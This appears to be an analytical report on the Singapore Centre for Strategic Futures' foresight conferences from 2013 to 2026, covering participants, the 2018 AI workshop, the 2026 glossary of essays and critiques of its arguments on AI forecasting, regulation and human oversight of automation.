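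CSF grouped the suggestions for coping under three headings and called them "breadcrumbs". The name came from a participant who described people's constant posting about themselves as a trail to help them find the way home.

The first was human contact. Participants expected place and physical presence to matter more in a digital world, and one foresaw "tangibility cults". The second was slowing down and doing things at the same time as other people. One participant said Silicon Valley had assumed that less friction is always better and had overlooked its benefits. A letter to the editor, for example, takes more care than a tweet. Proposals included sabbaticals, parental leave and meditation retreats, and one participant expected "monastic communities" that would live at a slower pace. The third was citizen participation in government and foresight, perhaps through games, so that people with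 conflicting stories could live together without any one story having to prevail.

Participants observed that the poor often travel longer to work and keep odd hours, while the rich have more leisure. This is a difficulty for deceleration, because without public money, sabbaticals and retreats would go mainly to people who already have time. Some also wondered whether participation would make governments more populist and less able to take unpopular but correct decisions, but CSF recorded no answer.

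### The AI-risk researchers in the room

Three of the 33 people on the 2019 participant list were known for work on the dangers of advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Huw Price, then Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, founded the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. The centre studies risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Andrew Critch was a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies how to build AI systems that reliably serve human interests. On its web page for the event, the Centre for Strategic Futures highlighted Tallinn and Price but not Critch.

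The conference report has no discussion of AI causing a catastrophe. Apart from the name of Tallinn's centre, the word "existential" appears only in a passage on long-term thinking, where the example is climate change. Participants named climate change, antibiotic resistance and the destruction of the global commons, but not AI, as problems that might force people to give up some individualism. The remark about evolution comes closest, though any of the three, or someone else, might have made it.

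The three may still have raised AI in a session or over dinner. CSF's summaries can understate talk of technology, as Snowden's notes on 2013 suggest. But the three may also have kept to the theme, which was society.

The Centre for Strategic Futures had already discussed AI at the 2018 workshop, held ten months before the conference with two Cambridge institutes, the one that Price and Tallinn had co-founded and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. *Foresight 2019*, its tenth-anniversary volume, includes a long summary of the workshop. Participants discussed existential risks and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person. One warned that such a system, if given only goals, would become a "savant" that puts all its energy into its task, and proposed raising it like a child for about 15 years. The same participant recognised that people could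 not then treat an autonomous being as a slave, which would be a problem if they had built it to serve them. The summary also includes a warning that talk of a national race in AI could encourage corner-cutting on safety.

Two other pieces in the volume suggest the same thing. Peter Ho classed AI among risks with a fast "clockspeed", which leave too little time and information to understand and manage them. In a short story by Yip Jia Qi, the government issues everyone a phone that senses emotions and advises them on being better citizens, and a laser in orbit kills a man for jaywalking. The office was willing to publish this story, so it probably was not censoring a few sentences about AI risk.

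The workshop may well explain why Tallinn and Price were invited, and perhaps why CSF felt no need to cover the same topics again. The safest inference is that when CSF staff chose the main ideas about Society 4.0, they left out the possibility that AI could end it.

### What came of the two conferences

At the end of the 2017 report, the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) called the ideas "seeds" for exploratory projects, as it had in 2015, and added that where they would lead "remains to be seen". In *Foresight 2019*, CSF wrote that the conference had revealed anxiety about the effects of rapid technological change, and that participants generally agreed the topic needed more exploration. CSF listed the 2018 AI workshop as part of its work on that theme, along with research and roundtables on human augmentation in 2017 and 2018. The conference may have encouraged this work but did not start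 it, since CSF had begun a series of conversations on the ethics and governance of AI in 2016.

An essay on identity in the same volume, by Liana Tang, CSF's deputy head in 2019, shows the clearest influence of the 2017 discussions. She credits the conference and keeps its distinction between the identity a state assigns, the one society assigns and the one a person claims. She also repeats the warning that a state tends to turn whatever it looks at to stone, so that official categories harden. Tang attributes this warning to Appiah, but CSF's conference report attributes it to an unnamed participant.

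Tang improves on the idea of a symbolic economy by asking who would have access to it. She argues that almost everyone may be able to gain status on social networks and in virtual worlds, while the poor could be shut out of meaningful status in the real world. This connects the symbolic economy to the prediction about elites and face-to-face contact, and partly answers the objection suggested by the Emirati example. She also worries that people who spend more time in virtual worlds could become an underclass with little control over the data companies collect about their behaviour.

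CSF said only that the insights from the 2019 conference "have informed further projects on emerging issues", and named no projects. Two essays in *Foresight 2021*, the next volume listed on CSF's *Foresight (Series)* page, take up subjects from the conference. In *Promises and Perils*, Tse (2021) writes about collective intelligence, the ability of groups to solve problems that no single member could, and argues that digital networks have made groups better at coordinating themselves. Tse had been on CSF's team for the 2019 conference, where participants hoped that games might help crowds solve problems together. CSF's *Digitally Vulnerable Digital Natives* is about the emotional state of young people who are always online, a subject similar to the 2019 discussion of loneliness and frayed attention. CSF describes that essay as part of its ongoing research into technology's impact on society.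 CSF was already pursuing that theme before July 2019, so the shared subjects are weak evidence that the conference prompted either essay.

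## The 2024 conference and the glossary published in 2026

The 2024 Foresight Conference was about hope, and its full theme was "A Season for Brave Ideas: Another Paradigm is Possible". The *Foresight Conference 2024* page of the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) lists the subthemes as "Another Architecture is Possible", "Another Belonging is Possible" and "Another Coexistence is Possible". CSF gives the year but not the dates, and explains the subthemes only as a search for better ways of thinking, working and living together.

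The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) chose the subject in response to the mood of 2024. CSF notes in the introduction to *Another ___ is Possible*, the glossary that came out of the conference, that 64 countries with 4 billion eligible voters held elections that year, and that more than 80% of incumbents lost seats or office. CSF wanted to make room for imagination when gloom "appeared to be a default". The 80% figure must be partly hindsight, since nobody had the full year's results while CSF was planning the event. It also combines governments that lost office with those that only lost seats, and people who vote a government out may be hopeful about the next one rather than gloomy.

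### Who took part

About 50 people attended, among whom the Centre for Strategic Futures names 40 participants and five sherpas. The sherpas were volunteer officials who served as facilitator, note-taker or "provocateur", depending on what each participant-led discussion needed. The participants included the economic historian Adam Tooze, the economist Ravi Menon, the science-fiction writers Chen Qiufan and Ken Liu, and the conflict mediator Adam Kahane. Snowden also attended, as he had in 2013.

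A few participants work on technology or write about it. Chen wrote the stories in *AI 2041* (2021), a book co-written with the investor Kai-Fu Lee about the future of AI. Schwartz works at Salesforce. According to FWD50, a conference on digital government, Aaron Maniam has moved from Oxford to the National University of Singapore and studies how governments can better use and regulate digital technology. Tallinn, Price and Critch, the AI-risk researchers who attended in 2019, are not on the 2024 list.

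### From nearly fifty proposals to fifteen essays

At the end of the conference, CSF asked participants to propose entries for a glossary of ideas worth considering or doing more of. Five groups proposed just under 50. CSF then spent several months selecting and editing entries, aiming to represent the discussions and cover a wide range. The finished glossary has 15 essays and a foreword. Each essay comes with a short summary for public servants, questions for them to ask about their own work, and references.

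The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) released the glossary, *Another__ is Possible*, on 30 June 2026 instead of a conference report. In the release notice, CSF explains that its work usually moves quickly "from event to output", and that it hoped something slower to make would travel further and last longer. CSF's history gives this some support. The trust formula in its 2013 conference report was too crude to use, and CSF needed two more years to turn it into a prototype game, whereas it developed the glossary before publishing it.

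The glossary doesn't describe any of the conference sessions. CSF's 2019 report, by contrast, came out in the same year as the conference it covered and set out what participants had said, including some of their disagreements. CSF also didn't publish the thirty or so proposals that it dropped or merged, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them were about AI.

Some essays draw on the published work of people who attended the conference. The idea of thermostatic governance comes partly from the political scientist Benjamin Cashore, and an essay on pace retells how Kahane sent two opponents from Guatemala's civil war on a walk together. But readers don't learn what Cashore or Kahane said in 2024, or whether anyone objected. CSF could have printed a list of the proposals, about a page long, alongside the essays.

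At least 18 months passed between the conference and the glossary, a delay that matters more for AI than for some other subjects. CSF wants these ideas to be available in a crisis, and an essay on how to disagree well should be as useful in 2030 as in 2024. But Peter Ho had already classed AI among the risks that move too fast for people to understand and manage. CSF last recorded consulting a website on 11 July 2025, so much of the research was probably finished a year before release. However, CSF calls the 2026 publication a "levelled-up" version, which suggests that an earlier one existed.

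### Technology in the fifteen essays

The Centre for Strategic Futures mentions AI by name in the foreword and in two essays, one on kapwa and one on sidecasting. Other technologies appear more often, usually to illustrate an idea about something else.

| Entry | Main idea | Technology in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Trite Pessimism | Cynicism can pass for realism | None of note |
| Epistemic Humility | Official knowledge leaves things out | A question about what dashboards miss |
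| Pluriverse | Communities differ over what a good life is | None of note |
| Jainism's Three Jewels | Avoid harm, hold views loosely, look from many sides | Microbes that digest oil or turn methane into protein |
| Thermostatic Governance | Keep the goal, adjust the settings | Cooling systems for computers |
| Virtuous Cycles | Small gains can compound | Solar power, batteries, open-source software |
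| Graceful Degradation | Lose capacity without collapsing | Power grids, the internet, the Voyager probes |
| Andante | Change should match the pace of the people affected | A passing mention of digitalisation |
| Kapwa | People are part of one another's lives | An AI tool for assessing earthquake damage |
| Affective Crisis Response | Feelings are part of a crisis | Nuclear war simulations |
| Sidecasting | Find new uses for what already exists | An AI choir, the Game Boy |
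| Merantau | People and ideas change as they travel | None of note |
| Philosophy of Subtraction | Remove what hides the essential | Software with deliberately few features |
| Generative Friction | Resistance can improve decisions | Smartphones, automation, early-warning radar |
| Argument for the Sake of Heaven | Disagree in order to find the truth | None of note |

Kapwa is a Filipino word for the kinship between oneself and others. In that essay, CSF describes the AI Safety Label, a project of Nesta, the British foundation whose head attended the 2019 conference. Nesta wanted people to help decide whether an AI tool meant to serve them is acceptable. It tested the idea in Antakya, a Turkish city devastated by earthquakes in 2023, with a tool that uses satellite images to assess damage. The team used simple animations to show 24 residents how the tool worked and how it might make mistakes.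 Residents compared its errors with those of the human-led process they had just been through, and one pointed out that responders in a large disaster are deeply affected and become less accurate too. The team summarised these views in a label that accompanies a technical evaluation by the Red Cross.

Comparing the tool with human assessors is sensible, because someone or something has to assess the damage. But 24 people can't represent a city, and CSF gives no error rates for the tool or for human assessors. Residents can judge which mistakes they would tolerate, but finding out how often the tool makes them requires the technical evaluation.

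The essay on sidecasting describes The Call, a project by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst with Serpentine Arts Technologies in London. Visitors sang into a microphone and heard an AI choir respond. The human singers behind the choir helped write a licence that lets contributors set conditions, such as non-commercial use, and withdraw permission later. CSF presents this as a way to be both "pro-consent and pro-AI".

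It is a good arrangement for choirs that deal directly with the artists. Withdrawing permission is harder than CSF suggests, though, because deleting a recording does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Asking millions of writers or musicians for consent would also be very different from asking a choir.

### Does AI forecasting narrow the imagination?

The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) makes its one general argument about AI in the foreword. It starts from "lostalgia", the participants' word for nostalgia about futures that never arrived, such as flying cars and moon colonies. CSF argues that these old images still influence people, who struggle to come up with new ones. It cites the critic Mark Fisher, who thought that culture was stuck repeating past styles.

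CSF then draws on the scholar Sun-Ha Hong to argue that forecasting systems, "from data analytics to AI", make the problem worse. They produce a flood of probabilities and dashboards, which give people what looks like a future but has little content. People try to choose the best of the outcomes they are shown and stop imagining others.

This could well happen. A statistical forecast extends patterns in past data, so it is poor at predicting things that have never occurred. And if a chart shows three outcomes with percentages, a meeting will probably spend its time on those three. But CSF gives no example of a forecast that had this effect, and its reference list has no section for the foreword. Researchers could test the claim by giving several groups of planners the same problem, showing a forecast to half the groups, and counting how many distinct futures each group considers.

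The earlier conferences give some reason to doubt this. In 2013 participants complained that well-known sets of scenarios were much alike, even though AI had not written them. Forecasts can also broaden what people imagine, as climate models did when they showed a future that few would have pictured on their own.

The argument also fits forecasting software better than generative AI, which can produce twenty scenarios on request. Those may be conventional too, because the models learn from existing text, but a foresight team can throw out the dull ones. The Centre for Strategic Futures discloses in its report on a 2021 event that it used generative AI to create the summary, and its handbook has a section called "AI and Foresight". Using AI for the summary does not contradict the foreword, since summarising a finished discussion is a different task from imagining a future.

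CSF also writes that the story of the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside, has become "uncomfortably relevant again". CSF is presumably referring to the workers who label data for AI companies, but does not say so explicitly.

### Rules that adjust as conditions change

Thermostatic Governance is probably the most useful entry for people who regulate technology, although it does not mention AI. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature, say 22°C, by heating it when it is colder and cooling it when it is warmer. The Centre for Strategic Futures wants officials to design policies the same way, with a fixed core aim, such as affordability or safety, and adjustable settings, such as subsidy levels or eligibility rules. Officials agree on the warning signals and responses in advance, so they can act without reopening the whole policy.

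CSF also wants the response to grow with the size of the disturbance. A household thermostat is a poor model for that, because its metal strip only switches the heating or cooling on and off. In policy, a benefit that rises gradually with unemployment works differently from one that starts at a threshold.

The main example comes from research by Cashore and Michael Howlett on publicly owned forests in the American Pacific Northwest. In the 1970s, federal laws made protecting endangered species a goal and required agencies to revise their land plans to keep certain species viable. The northern spotted owl was an indicator of the forest's health. When its numbers collapsed late in that decade, land agencies with strong ties to the timber industry challenged the evidence. Campaigners sued and won the owl a place on the endangered list, which obliged the agencies to plan for its recovery. Opponents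 tried to stall again once it became clear how much timber would be lost, but the White House held that logging had to stay within the law. Policy then changed quickly on public land but little on private land, where the owl was also in decline.

The contrast with private land is good evidence that the rules mattered. But although CSF writes that data on ecological decline would "automatically trigger" changes, by its own account people had to go to court. A rule of this kind seems to need a measurement that the regulated side can't easily dispute, and an outsider with the right to enforce it. For a new technology, the measurement may be the harder part, because people can count owls but would struggle to agree on a number that shows when a technology has become too dangerous. The entry is also hard to square with the foreword's complaint about dashboards, since a thermostat needs a reading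 to work.

### Failing in stages

Graceful Degradation is about systems that lose part of their capacity and keep working. The electricity grid is the clearest example. Most appliances need a steady frequency of 50 or 60 hertz. If demand exceeds supply, the turbines slow, the frequency drops and damage can spread through everything that depends on it. Automated load shedding prevents this by disconnecting lower-priority users. Some neighbourhoods temporarily lose power or get a lower voltage, but the rest of the grid keeps working.

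The Centre for Strategic Futures asks officials to think about digital platforms and other essential services in this way, but does not mention AI. The ranking is the hardest part, because someone has to decide beforehand who loses power first, and that is a political choice even if a machine carries it out. Fallbacks also cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. An agency that moves a service online and lets its counter staff go saves money, but has no staff to fall back on if the website fails.

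CSF gets one of its other examples wrong. It describes ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as a Cold War project to keep communications working if parts of the network were lost. Katie Hafner and Matthew Lyon, whose history of the internet CSF lists as a reference, reject that story because ARPANET's builders wanted to let researchers share computers. The network did cope well with broken links, so CSF's engineering point still holds.

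### Friction, and people in the loop

In Generative Friction, the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) argues that disagreement and inconvenience can improve a decision. A participant in 2019 had similarly said that Silicon Valley overlooked the benefits of friction. CSF's longest example is the rebuilding of Nepal after the 2015 earthquake. To get a housing grant, families had to show land certificates, even where ownership was based on lineage rather than deeds, and the first catalogue of approved designs left out local building traditions. Aid organisations helped residents deal with the rules, and in 2017 the government responded to feedback with a revised catalogue of 17 designs. About three-quarters of more than 850,000 eligible households finished rebuilding. Officials did learn from the resistance, but families waited for homes in the meantime, so a better first catalogue would have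 been preferable.

The essay ends by discussing automation, though CSF does not name AI. CSF writes that people who design automated systems often see humans as friction to remove. As a counterexample, it recalls a Cold War alert in which American radar seemed to show a massive fleet of Soviet bombers. An officer examined the signal more closely and found a flock of geese. An automatic response might have led to escalation.

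CSF picked only cases in which the machine was wrong and the person was right, and it lists no source for them. Its essay on Affective Crisis Response has a counterexample, from simulations of nuclear crises at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in the 1950s. In a version designed by mathematicians, the human players reasoned from probabilities and launched a nuclear war almost immediately. When social scientists designed the game and made players imagine the suffering, the players went beyond the rules to avoid a nuclear war. The players may also have differed, but both versions had people in the loop, so their presence alone is not much of a safeguard. An official who has to approve a machine's recommendation also needs enough time and information to disagree with it.

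### Futures Conversation 2026

The Centre for Strategic Futures continued to hold large discussions between the 2019 and 2024 Foresight Conferences through a separate flagship series called Futures Conversations. The first, in October 2021, was on the changing nature of power. At the second known edition, *Futures Conversation 2023*, participants discussed how new media and technologies blur reality.

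The theme in 2026 was "K-shaped world", according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Futures Conversation 2026* (2026) page. The K stands for a split in which one group rises as another falls. *Investing in a K-shaped economy* (Kuo, 2026) applies the term to an economy that depends on richer households' spending while poorer households have trouble getting by. On 30 July 2026, the event page gave only the theme and did not mention AI. AI would fit the theme, since earlier participants had often worried that machines would mainly enrich their owners.
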